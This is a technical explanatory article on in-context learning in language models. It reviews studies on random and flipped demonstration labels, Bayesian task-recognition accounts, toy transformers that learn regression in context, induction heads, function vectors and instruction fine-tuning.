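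The contributions of demonstrations are harder to separate, because the same lines of text can convey the task, the answer format and part of the method. Researchers have to change one feature of the examples at a time and check whether the performance gain remains.

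## Experiments that changed the demonstrations

Researchers began giving models demonstrations with wrong labels to test whether the models use the rule the demonstrations show. If demonstrations only help a model recognise a task it already knows, wrong labels should barely reduce its accuracy, as long as the task stays recognisable. If the model learns the rule from the demonstrations, it should follow the labels even when they are wrong.

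### One review with four kinds of label

The two accounts make different predictions for different kinds of wrong label. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its tests with snippets of film reviews. The prompt contains two labelled reviews, and the model has to label a third, "A smile on your face". The table adds a version with random labels, in which a coin toss assigned both reviews a negative label.

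| Labels | "Contains no wit" | "Very good viewing" | Predicted answer if the model only recognises the task | Predicted answer if it only learns from the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Negative | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Random | Negative | Negative | Positive | No better than chance over many prompts |
| Flipped | Positive | Negative | Positive | Negative |
| Meaningless | Foo | Bar | A guess between Foo and Bar | Bar |

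Both accounts predict the same answer when the demonstrations have correct labels, but different answers when the labels are flipped. Researchers still grade the answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the flipped labels perfectly scores 0%.

Meaningless labels such as "Foo" and "Bar" remove the conflict, because the model doesn't already associate them with praise or criticism. But a model that answers "Bar" correctly may have learned from the examples only which label means praise and which means criticism. It may already have been able to tell the two apart.

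### Random labels

Frieda Rong ran an early experiment of this kind on GPT-3 and described it in a 2021 Stanford blog post. According to Wei and colleagues, Rong replaced ordinary labels with characters that were neither letters nor numbers. Later researchers cited the post as a sign that models may depend more on correct labels in artificial tasks than in ordinary language tasks.

The best-known result seemed to favour recognition. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights, including GPT-3. They scored each model with a direct method, which compares the probabilities of the possible labels given the input, and a channel method, which compares the probabilities of the input given each label. They put 16 examples in each prompt and used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, though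 they could afford to run GPT-3 on only six.

Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all the set-ups. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. When every label was wrong, GPT-J still kept 97% of its gain from examples in multiple choice, but its classification score fell by nearly 10 points.

Other changes lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with random sentences from elsewhere, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups they tried. With the direct method, scores were 5 to 16 points lower when the labels were random English words than when they were random labels from the real set. Taking away either the inputs or the labels removed most or all of the benefit of the examples. The examples therefore helped mainly by showing the kind of text, the possible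 answers and the layout.

Min and colleagues concluded that the models did not learn new tasks if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels from the examples, but that they did if it includes adapting to the format and the range of possible answers. The researchers agreed with Reynolds and McDonell that examples mostly help a model locate a task, but thought that examples were also the clearest way of doing so.

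One weakness of the finding is that random labels can't lower a model's accuracy much if it already performs at chance. Min and colleagues acknowledged that, with the direct method, three of their models often did no better than chance at classification even with correct labels.

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) challenged the result more directly. Its experiments covered 17 classification datasets, mostly with GPT-J and the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX, and fitted a straight line to the scores on each:

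accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × percentage of correct labels

A slope β₁ of zero would mean that correct labels make no difference. The average slope was 0.309, so each additional 1% of wrong labels lowered the score by about 0.3 points. On a task with two labels, random labels are wrong about half the time, which would lower the score by about 15 points. The slopes ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 across datasets, and were lowest where the model could barely do the task.

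The two studies' results differed partly because they measured performance differently. The later study's higher figures came from the direct method and plain accuracy, while Min and colleagues had used both the direct and channel methods and, for classification, an F1 score that gives rare and common labels equal weight. The channel method reduced the effect of wrong labels in the later experiments too.

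On one hate-speech dataset, GPT-J scored 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones, so its score with wrong labels can't have been above 20%. Such a low score may not mean that it followed the individual examples. If most posts in such a dataset have the same correct label, most of the wrong labels will also be the same, and a model could score very low just by repeating the most common wrong label. The original finding holds on average for the set-ups that Min and colleagues tested, but it doesn't show that models ignore labels in general.

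### Flipped and meaningless labels

Flipped labels, unlike random ones, offer the model a different rule to follow. Wei and colleagues flipped a growing share of the labels in two-way classification tasks, using 16 examples for each label and 100 test questions for each dataset. When they flipped every label, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The lowest score among Google's PaLM models, which had up to 540 billion weights, was 31%. Smaller models changed their answers much less, and the accuracy of the GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing.

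A simple calculation gives an idea of how far a model followed the flipped rule. Suppose it applies that rule to a share λ of the questions and its usual judgement to the rest, and that a is its accuracy with correct labels. Then

accuracy with flipped labels = (1 − λ)a + λ(1 − a)

For text-davinci-002, λ is about 0.84. A score of 50% gives a λ of 0.5, but a model that guessed every time would get the same score. In either case, the labels affected GPT-3's answers.

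Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override the usual meaning of a label. PaLM provides the best evidence, because its three sizes had the same training data and method. The comparison between GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 is weaker evidence, since OpenAI trained the later model differently and had not published its size.

With "Foo" and "Bar" as labels, larger models again lost less accuracy than smaller ones, but the size needed to beat chance depended on the task. Even small models could beat chance on film reviews. On RTE, a two-label entailment benchmark, PaLM was near chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters and well above it with 540 billion.

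### Measuring recognition and learning separately

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave task recognition and task learning the definitions used here. A model that only recognises a task uses the example inputs and the labels, but not the way they are paired. Its prediction would be the same if someone shuffled the labels among the examples:

p(label | question, paired examples) = p(label | question, inputs, labels)

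Pan and colleagues used random labels to measure recognition and abstract labels, such as numbers, to measure learning. They also removed task descriptions from the prompts with abstract labels. Abstract labels can still carry associations, as "0" did with negative reviews, so they drew a new pairing of labels and categories for every test question.

The experiments used models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families and 16 classification datasets. With random labels, scores stayed roughly level as the models grew or the number of examples rose. With eight examples, even the smallest GPT-3 model, which has 350 million weights, scored about 10 points above guessing. With abstract labels, small models did poorly however many examples they had, but large models improved steadily with more examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did about as well with abstract labels as with correct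 ones.

These results explain much of the disagreement with Min and colleagues, who mostly used 16 examples and models with at most 13 billion weights. Pan and colleagues also found little difference between correct and random labels in small models. As model size increased, scores improved with correct labels but not with random ones, so the difference grew.

GPT-3 learned new labels for categories in Pan and colleagues' study but could not reverse familiar labels in Wei and colleagues' study. These results do not necessarily conflict, because reversing a label is harder and requires the model to act against what it learned in training. The type of task also mattered, as scores with abstract labels rose more steeply with model size on sentiment than on entailment, which requires the harder judgment of how two sentences relate.

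### Tests on newer models

Later tests support the distinction between random and flipped labels, but not a sharp model-size threshold for following flipped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5% of film-review sentences correctly after eight correct examples and 47.4% after eight flipped ones. With a single flipped example, its accuracy fell by only 5 to 10 points on sentiment tasks.

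The flipped label always differs from the correct one, so no answer could be both correct and in line with the flipped rule. The absence of such answers therefore does not support the conclusion Krishna Kumar drew from it, that models of this size cannot override the meaning of labels. By the calculation above from the accuracy figures, the model either followed the flipped rule about half the time or was so confused that it guessed.

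Flipped examples even helped on one task. When Llama had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing, its accuracy was 40.6% with no examples, 71.6% with flipped examples and 78.4% with correct ones. The flipped examples could not have taught it the right rule, so they probably helped by making the task or the expected answers clearer.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) also tested small models, some with little more than a billion weights, and scored them on whether they gave the flipped answer. Flipped examples raised every small model's score on the tasks that depended on understanding the text in the prompt. This shows that small models can use the flipped rule, though they may not have followed it most of the time.

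A model's prior knowledge also affects how easily it learns a new pairing. Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, found that models with up to 13 billion weights readily learned arbitrary pairs of letters and numbers but often failed to learn false facts, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Rome. About 73% of the failures came from attending too much to the most recent examples, and Kim found none in which the model gave the fact it had already learned.

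The pairing of inputs with labels matters most when a network has no stored meanings to rely on. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026), a small transformer trained specifically to do tasks from examples scored 78.3%, but its score fell to chance, at 49.6%, when the labels were shuffled.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reproduced the random-label finding on newer models, then gave every example the same label. Six base models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with up to 8 billion weights, classified descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" as dog or cat. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", the models identified no more than 12% of the dogs. The largest, Qwen3-8B, got 86% right with balanced labels, 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and none when all eight were.

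Liu takes this as a failure, with models retrieving labels instead of reasoning about the question. But eight examples labelled "cat" also fit the rule "always answer cat", so a good learner might well do the same. Another version mixed five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex", as labels. The models put 42 to 67% of the probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". This supports the earlier finding that models learn from the examples which answers are possible, even when the labels follow no usable rule.

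The collapse may not extend to larger models with clear instructions. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested GPT-4o on artificial yes-or-no tasks with only negatively labeled examples in the prompt. Its average accuracy was at least as high as with the usual mix of labels, though more variable.

### Why random and flipped labels can have different effects

The same model can look as if it only recognises tasks in one experiment and learns them in another. Suppose that it begins by treating the usual meaning of the labels as 1,000 times more likely than the flipped meaning. Suppose also that it expects 30% of labels to be mistakes. Each wrong label then raises the odds of the flipped meaning by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each correct label lowers them by the same factor:

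odds of the flipped meaning = (1/1,000) × (7/3)^(wrong labels − correct labels)

| Examples in the prompt | Odds of the flipped or new meaning (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| 16 with random labels | Usually far below even; above even in about 1% of prompts |
| 8 with flipped labels | About 0.9 to 1 |
| 16 with flipped labels | About 770 to 1 |
| 3 with meaningless labels | About 13 to 1 |

When the demonstrations have random labels, the correct and incorrect ones largely cancel out, so the model keeps its original mapping from inputs to labels. The same number of flipped labels overrides that mapping, because they are all evidence for the opposite one. When the labels are meaningless, the model needs few examples to learn which label goes with which class, because the two possible pairings start out equally likely.

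This calculation includes all three influences on the balance between recognition and learning. The number of examples, K, limits how much evidence can build up. Model size affects how much evidence the model gets from each example. If a smaller model's odds change by a factor of only 1.2 with each example, it will still favor the usual meaning by about three to one after 32 flipped examples. The task affects both the starting odds and the factor. For example, a model that can't determine whether one sentence implies another gets little evidence from a label that depends on it.

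Real models are less orderly than the calculation assumes. For instance, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* that models attend more to examples that identify the task unambiguously. But the calculation shows that the results of Min and colleagues are compatible with those of Wei and colleagues, even for a single model.

### Learning an unfamiliar rule

The sentiment tests require a model to learn at most new names for familiar categories, but Wei and colleagues also tried a task without familiar categories. Each example was a list of 16 random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, with a label that showed which side of a hidden boundary it fell on. After 16 examples of each kind, the largest of OpenAI's Codex models classified new lists about 19 percentage points better than guessing, and the smaller ones did at most 9 points better. With 100 test questions,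 luck could explain a lead of 9 points but is very unlikely to explain one of 19.

De Wynter ran a much larger test with nine computer science tasks, such as checking whether a string of symbols contains a certain pattern or whether a path leads out of a maze. The inputs used artificial symbols so the models could rely less on knowledge of language. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5 received up to 100 examples and made about 1.9 million predictions each. De Wynter also made 5% of the labels wrong on purpose, so a model that had learned a task could score at most 95%.

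Averaged across the four models, the best results were 94% on finding the pattern, 80% on parity and 61% on checking whether one string reversed another. Branwen had found that GPT-3 stayed at 50:50 on parity however many examples he added, but GPT-4o reached 90% with its best prompt. Prompts with 50 or 100 examples, rather than a handful, gave the highest averages on most of the tasks.

Some of the improvement came from learning the answer format. On one maze task, prompts without an instruction scored 9% with two examples and 77% with 100. Guessing yes or no would score about 50%, so at 9% most answers were in the wrong format. Only the roughly 27 points above chance are evidence that the models had learned the rule.

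De Wynter's best evidence for learning came from replacing the instructions with random words. Accuracy was very low at first, but with enough examples it came close to the accuracy with sensible instructions. The examples must have provided most of the information the models needed, whether or not the models matched it to something from training.

But accuracy fell when the test items came from a different distribution than the examples, especially when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. De Wynter requires a learner to keep its accuracy under such changes, and so concluded that in-context learning is a weak form of learning. That standard is demanding, since simple methods such as decision trees, which de Wynter trained on 2,000 examples, also did worse on unfamiliar distributions in every task except parity. The language models dated from 2023 and 2024, and the study left out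 models trained to reason at length, so the scores are a poor guide to what systems could do in 2026.

Experiments with small networks suggest that a model may draw on rules it already knows even when a task looks new. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, trained a GPT-2 model on mathematical functions and then gave it examples of functions outside its training. It struggled, and they concluded that it was choosing among the functions it already knew. Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, argue that models do more than recall their training text but do not carry out an independent symbolic procedure.

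Pan and colleagues acknowledged that their measure of learning might also capture an advanced form of recognition, in which a model succeeds with abstract labels by matching the pattern to a concept from its training. Changing the labels cannot distinguish this from learning, because a network that learns a new rule will give the same answers as one that retrieves that rule from its training.

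## How a network with fixed weights can adapt to examples

A network with fixed weights can adapt to examples only through its activations. To find out what computation in the activations could produce the network's answers, researchers have worked out what a good predictor of text should do with examples, trained small networks on synthetic data, and altered language models' activations during a forward pass.

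### Shifting belief among known tasks

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that a model treats a prompt as it does any other document, by inferring what kind of text it is reading. They called this the concept. A document usually keeps to one subject and form, and a model has to infer the concept to predict the next word well. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the model would infer that the text pairs people with nationalities and continue with "Polish".

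The probability of an answer therefore depends on the two factors that nostalgebraist had separated in 2020: how probable each task is, given the prompt, and how well the model does that task. Bayes' rule adds how the probability of each task changes as examples accumulate. If each example is R times likelier under the intended task than under the alternatives, then after K examples

odds of the intended task = prior odds × Rᴷ

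Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 99 and R is 10. Suppose also that the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.80 when it is doing the intended task and 0.05 when it is doing something else.

| Examples (invented figures) | Probability of the intended task | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
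| 50 | Almost 1 | 0.80 |

The score rises steeply with K, but the model's skill at the task is 0.80 throughout. This is task recognition in its purest form.

Examples after the fourth add less than one point in total, so the calculation does not explain improvements that continue up to K = 50, such as those de Wynter found on artificial tasks. Weaker evidence would spread the gains over more examples. If R were 1.1, the intended task would reach a probability of only 0.54 after 50 examples. But then each example would fit the wrong tasks almost as well as the right one, which is hard to believe when the example is a solved sum. nostalgebraist's objection to the 50 examples of addition therefore applies to this account too.

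A few-shot prompt also differs from ordinary text. Real biographies do not jump from "German" to another person's name, and because such jumps are improbable under every concept, they make the right concept harder to infer. Xie and colleagues proved that inference still succeeds if each example provides more information about the concept than the jumps obscure, which is easier with longer examples. Both the inputs and the labels provide evidence of the concept, which is consistent with Min and colleagues' finding that unrelated inputs often hurt performance more than random labels did.

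To test the theory, the researchers trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text, generated from five concepts. These were toy models, but they reproduced several features of GPT-3's results:

- Accuracy rose with the number of examples, from 0 to 64.
- A 16-layer transformer used examples better than a 12-layer one (85% against 81%), although both predicted held-out text equally well.
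- Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%.
- In some settings the first examples lowered accuracy and later ones restored it, as on LAMBADA.

When the prompts came from five concepts absent from training, the examples no longer helped. The recognition account predicts this result, but training on only five concepts does little to make a network more general.

The theory has since become less idealised. Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, point out that earlier proofs assumed a model that reproduces the statistics of its training text almost perfectly. One of those proofs also implied that examples always make the task clearer, but in practice they don't always do so. Jiao and colleagues account for some tasks being much more common in training than others, and derive a threshold for when examples help.

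Bayesian inference can also choose from a continuous range of possible tasks, such as every straight line through a point, rather than from a short list. In that case, finding the right one from examples is what statisticians ordinarily call learning.

### Learning algorithms in small transformers

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) studied this in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* using linear functions, which multiply each number in the input by a fixed coefficient and add up the results. With two numbers per input, a prompt might show that (1, 0) gives 3 and (0, 1) gives 5, then end with (2, 1). The correct output is 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11. In the study, each input had 20 numbers, and every training prompt used a new set of random coefficients. The network was a small version of GPT-2 with 9.5 million weights and was not trained on any text.

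After training, the researchers fixed the weights and tested the network on functions it had not seen. They scaled the error so that always answering zero would give an error of about 1. With 20 examples, just enough to determine the coefficients, the network's error was 0.02, and with 40 it was 0.0006. Least squares, the standard statistical method, reaches zero error with 20 examples.

The network could not have done this by recalling a function from training. Its training included 32 million sets of coefficients, but using the closest of them for each new function would still give an error of about 0.2. When the researchers trained it on only 10,000 sets, the closest match would give an error of about 0.5, yet the network did about as well on new functions as it had with 32 million. It had therefore learned a method for working out coefficients from examples. Similar training produced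 networks that could fit decision trees and small neural networks to the examples in a prompt.

This is the best evidence that a forward pass can do task learning. But the network had learned in training that every prompt contains a linear function, so only the coefficients were new. The bandit problems in RL² were similar, since every machine came from one family. The result also fits the Bayesian account, because for coefficients drawn the way Garg and colleagues drew them, least squares gives exactly the average prediction that follows from Bayes' rule.

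What method might such a network use? von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer can do the work of one gradient update. Take a linear model whose coefficients all start at zero, and let xᵢ and yᵢ be the input and answer of example i. One step of gradient descent on the squared error over K examples, with step size η, changes its prediction for a new input x from zero to

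prediction = (η/K) × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

where xᵢ · x is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two inputs. An attention layer can compute this directly. It measures how well the current position matches each earlier one, then adds up information from the earlier positions in proportion to the match. Here the match is xᵢ · x and the information is yᵢ. In the two-number example, with η = 2, the formula gives 3 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 11, the right answer after one step. Most problems need more steps, and a network can take them by using more layers.

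The construction only shows that suitable weights exist, so the researchers also trained toy networks on regression problems to see what weights training would produce. A trained one-layer network made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, and its weights matched the construction. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to transform the inputs between steps. All these networks used a simplified form of attention that omits the step that normally turns match scores into positive shares adding up to one.

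von Oswald and colleagues described these networks as mesa-optimisers, the kind of system that had worried some readers of the GPT-3 paper in 2020. The inner objective here was to fit the examples in the prompt, which is much narrower than the lasting goals in those discussions. The researchers hypothesised that language models adapt by similar means, but expected their findings to explain "a limited part of a complex process".

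### How far the regression results apply to language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that showing some transformer can imitate gradient descent does not show that a language model does. The regression networks were trained on prompts made up of examples from one family of tasks, whereas a language model is trained on ordinary text. Jiao and colleagues make the same criticism.

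In a model with the dimensions of LLaMA-7B, the construction would also need some weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, but the real matrices are far less sparse. The construction requires specific weights, but GPT-J's weights kept changing during a stretch of training when its ability to use examples stayed about the same.

The order of the examples provides a more direct test of whether in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent. Gradient descent on a batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference, whereas a language model's answers depend on the order of the examples in its prompt. Shen and colleagues confirmed this difference on LLaMA-7B with ten orderings of eight labelled news items. This rules out an exact equivalence with batch gradient descent, though not a looser resemblance. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on examples also changed its predictions in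 different ways from putting them in its prompt. The researchers concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

The regression studies therefore show what the architecture can do after suitable training, though the choice of architecture may not matter much. In *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that a toy network trained to fill in hidden answers, as BERT fills in hidden words, learned functions from a prompt about as well as a GPT-2-style network.

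### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the mechanism in networks trained on real text. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel. Their 2022 paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied one type, the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely.

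Completing a repeated pair of tokens, such as "cat sat", takes two attention heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "sat" now records that "cat" came before. When the model reaches the second "cat", the other head attends to the position with that record and makes "sat" a likelier next token. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training, so the model can use an association that exists only in the prompt.

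A network that only copies earlier tokens exactly cannot translate "cheese" after the example "sea otter => loutre de mer", because "fromage" is not in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues proposed that some induction heads also match approximately, finding an earlier token similar to the current one and predicting something similar to what followed it. They suggested that such heads might account for most in-context learning in large models.

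"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) examined 34 transformers and reported more than 50,000 tests in which the researchers disabled individual attention heads. Early in training, induction heads appeared at the same time as a sudden improvement in the models' use of context. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads could form earlier or later, the timing of the improvement shifted too. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of their ability to use context. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational, as the researchers acknowledged.

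"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" scored models on how much better they predict the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This measure is broader than few-shot accuracy. Names and phrases recur, so a model can do better late in a text without having identified any task.

### Internal states that carry a task

In 2023 two groups found that the effect of the examples can be captured in a single list of numbers and moved to a different prompt. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the answer is "Yellow". They first ran the model on the examples with "Plum" in place of "Corn" and saved a middle layer's activations at the last arrow. Then they ran it on "Corn →" alone, replacing the activations at the arrow with the saved ones. The second run had no access to the examples except through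 the saved activations, which came from a prompt that did not mention corn.

Researchers tested 18 simple tasks on models with up to 30 billion weights. The transplanted state preserved 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples in the prompt. Without examples or a transplant, the models reached only 10 to 20%.

The transplanted state could also override the examples in the prompt. When the examples gave the next letter of the alphabet but the state came from a capitalisation task, the model capitalised 77% of the time. For translation from French, the words most closely associated with the state included "English" and "translate", neither of which was in the prompt.

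In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues traced such states to particular attention heads. They recorded each head's average output over many prompts for a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task, replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, they selected the ten heads with the largest effects and added up their average outputs for each task to get that task's function vector. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six tasks, before and after the researchers added the vector to the activations about a third of the way through the network.

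| Model | No examples | No examples, with the vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

The test included only questions that the model answered correctly with ten proper examples, so the figures measure how much of that performance the vector restored. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When given 'The word "x", means', with a real word in place of x, GPT-J produced the word's opposite 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

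Todd and colleagues stress that a function vector triggers a procedure rather than carrying it out. Adding the vector in the late layers had little effect, which suggests that the layers after the usual insertion point carry out the procedure. A vector of a few thousand numbers is too small to hold a French dictionary, so the translations must come from the weights. These results are the most direct support for task recognition in real language models. The Codex researchers had accepted "model surgery" as a way of revealing a model's abilities. By that standard, inserting the vector showed that GPT-J could give antonyms without examples, although this ability did not appear with the plain prompt.

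The tasks were all familiar, though, such as plurals, capital cities and past tenses. A vector could in principle also specify a rule the model had just inferred. Hendel and colleagues note that they tested only simple tasks with one-token answers and did not explain how the model forms or uses the vector.

### Which heads matter for few-shot scores

Induction heads and function vectors were rival explanations of in-context learning until Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They ranked the attention heads in each model twice, by how strongly each head acted as an induction head and as a function-vector head, and took the top 2% of each ranking. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. But heads that ranked high on one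 measure tended to rank fairly high on the other, so disabling one kind could also weaken the other.

To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, the researchers disabled each kind in turn while sparing the top heads of the other. They tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling the function-vector heads hurt accuracy badly, while disabling the induction heads hurt it about as little as disabling heads chosen at random. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

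Much of the conflict with the earlier work came from the choice of measure. On the comparison between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Olsson and colleagues had explained a real effect, though not mainly few-shot accuracy. The two mechanisms may still be related, because many function-vector heads were induction heads earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the opposite direction, and they speculate that simple copying helps a network learn the more abstract mechanism.

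### How the examples add up

If a function vector represents the task, each additional example should change it in some regular way. Wang and colleagues, in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured this on language models, chiefly Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights. They blocked the model's attention so that the final position could draw on only one example and the question, and recorded the resulting vector vᵢ. They repeated this for each example and compared the results with the vector v from the whole prompt. It was close to a weighted sum:

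v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The sum and the real vector had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. When the researchers inserted the sum into a prompt without examples, it restored most of the real vector's effect. These tests used three to ten examples, and a preliminary check used 20.

How much each example counts depends on the other examples. In ordinary prompts, later examples tend to count for more, but this bias weakens as the model processes each example in light of the earlier ones. The same processing strengthens the model's preference for unambiguous examples. For example, if the task is to write words in capitals, "cat → CAT" is less ambiguous than "NATO → NATO", which could also be an example of copying.

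The additive effect of examples fits the Bayesian account, in which each example adds to the log odds and an ambiguous one adds little. It is also consistent with a learned algorithm, because the gradient step in von Oswald and colleagues' construction is a sum with one term per example.

### Separate mechanisms for recognition and learning

Kim tried to separate the task from the individual pairings by moving activations between prompts in nine language models. In one test, the source prompt paired people's names with foods and the target prompt paired names with sports. Kim took the output of a late feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each position separately, from the source run and inserted it into the target run to see whether food words became more likely. A second test checked whether moving activations from a prompt that pairs Tim with basketball into one that pairs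 him with tennis makes the model answer "basketball".

Kim reports a transfer rate of 100% for the type of task and 62% for the specific pairing. Activations from another prompt of the same type preserved 113.8% of the benefit of examples on average, compared with 0.9% for a different type. The figure can exceed 100% because the transplanted signal is sometimes stronger than the original. Models also depended less on this signal when they had already learned the answers (a rank correlation of −0.596 over 28 combinations of task and model).

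Kim considers this proof of two separable mechanisms, but the two tests were not equivalent. To transfer a pairing, Kim replaced the entire state at the final position, which would include any information about the type of task. A rise in the probability of food words shows only that the model has the right category of answer. This result is closer to Min and colleagues' finding about the range of possible labels than to evidence that the model recognised a particular task from training.

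In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), Gibson, Cui and Reddy trained a toy model, a two-layer transformer, on sequences from Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the present one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities for moving between them. The researchers could choose how many different chains the network saw in training and test it on new ones.

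When trained on few chains, the network memorised each chain's table of probabilities. It used the sequence in the prompt to identify the chain, then retrieved that chain's probabilities. This strategy, called task recognition, needs only a short sequence but fails on a new chain. When trained on many chains, the network instead used task learning, in which it counted what had followed earlier occurrences of the current state. This works for any chain. The two strategies used different circuits. For task recognition, the network pooled the whole sequence into an internal summary, a kind of task vector, which later parts of the network decoded. For task learning, it used an induction head.

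The strategy the network ended up using depended on the number of chains, with two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, the memorising circuit formed first. Between the two, the network learned the general method, then replaced it with memorised tables as training continued. Above the upper threshold, it had too many chains to store and kept the general method. Branwen had argued in 2020 that varied enough training text would make memorising a losing strategy, and that happened here in a network small enough to trace.

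Gibson and colleagues used chains that were all about equally common, whereas some tasks in web text occur constantly and others hardly ever. A language model could store the common tasks and still need a general method for the rest. It would then use the same weights to recognise translation, a task it had stored, and to learn an arbitrary code from the prompt.

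## Demonstrations after models were trained to follow instructions

The large gaps between GPT-3's zero-shot and few-shot scores arose partly because GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to predict text, and often needed more than a bare request to answer in the right form. From 2021, developers fine-tuned such models to follow instructions, and on many familiar tasks a plain request then gave most of the benefit that examples had given. Examples still help when a request doesn't specify the form of the answer or when the prompt has to supply information missing from the model's training, and their order can still change the result.

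### Fine-tuning on instructions

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, with ten wordings for each dataset, and fine-tuned a base model of 137 billion weights on the mixture. They called the result FLAN. They grouped the datasets into 12 types of task and, to test FLAN on one type, trained a separate version without any datasets of that type. For example, the version they tested on translation was fine-tuned without any translation datasets.

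Given no examples, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. Those counts use the prompt wording that did best on development questions, the kind of tuning that Perez and colleagues had criticised. The FLAN scores in this table are averages over all wordings.

| Task | Base model, no examples | FLAN, no examples | FLAN, up to 16 examples | GPT-3, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
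| Romanian to English (BLEU) | 9.7 | 36.8 | 38.2 | 39.5 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 41.8 | 77.4 | 77.2 | 65.4 |
| ANLI, third round (entailment) | 39.3 | 47.0 | 42.8 | 40.2 |
| CB (entailment) | 42.9 | 64.1 | 82.6 | 82.1 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 3.2 | 18.6 | 27.2 | 29.9 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 68.3 | 67.3 | 72.3 | 77.7 |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 57.0 | 56.4 | 59.4 | 79.3 |

With five example translations, the base model scored 37.5 on Romanian. Fine-tuning on other tasks raised its zero-shot score to almost the same level. Since this fine-tuning can't have taught the model Romanian, it must have taught it to recognize a request for a translation and carry it out. The first example pair in a GPT-3 prompt probably had the same effect. After fine-tuning, the model relied much less on the prompt, and more on its weights, to recognize the task.

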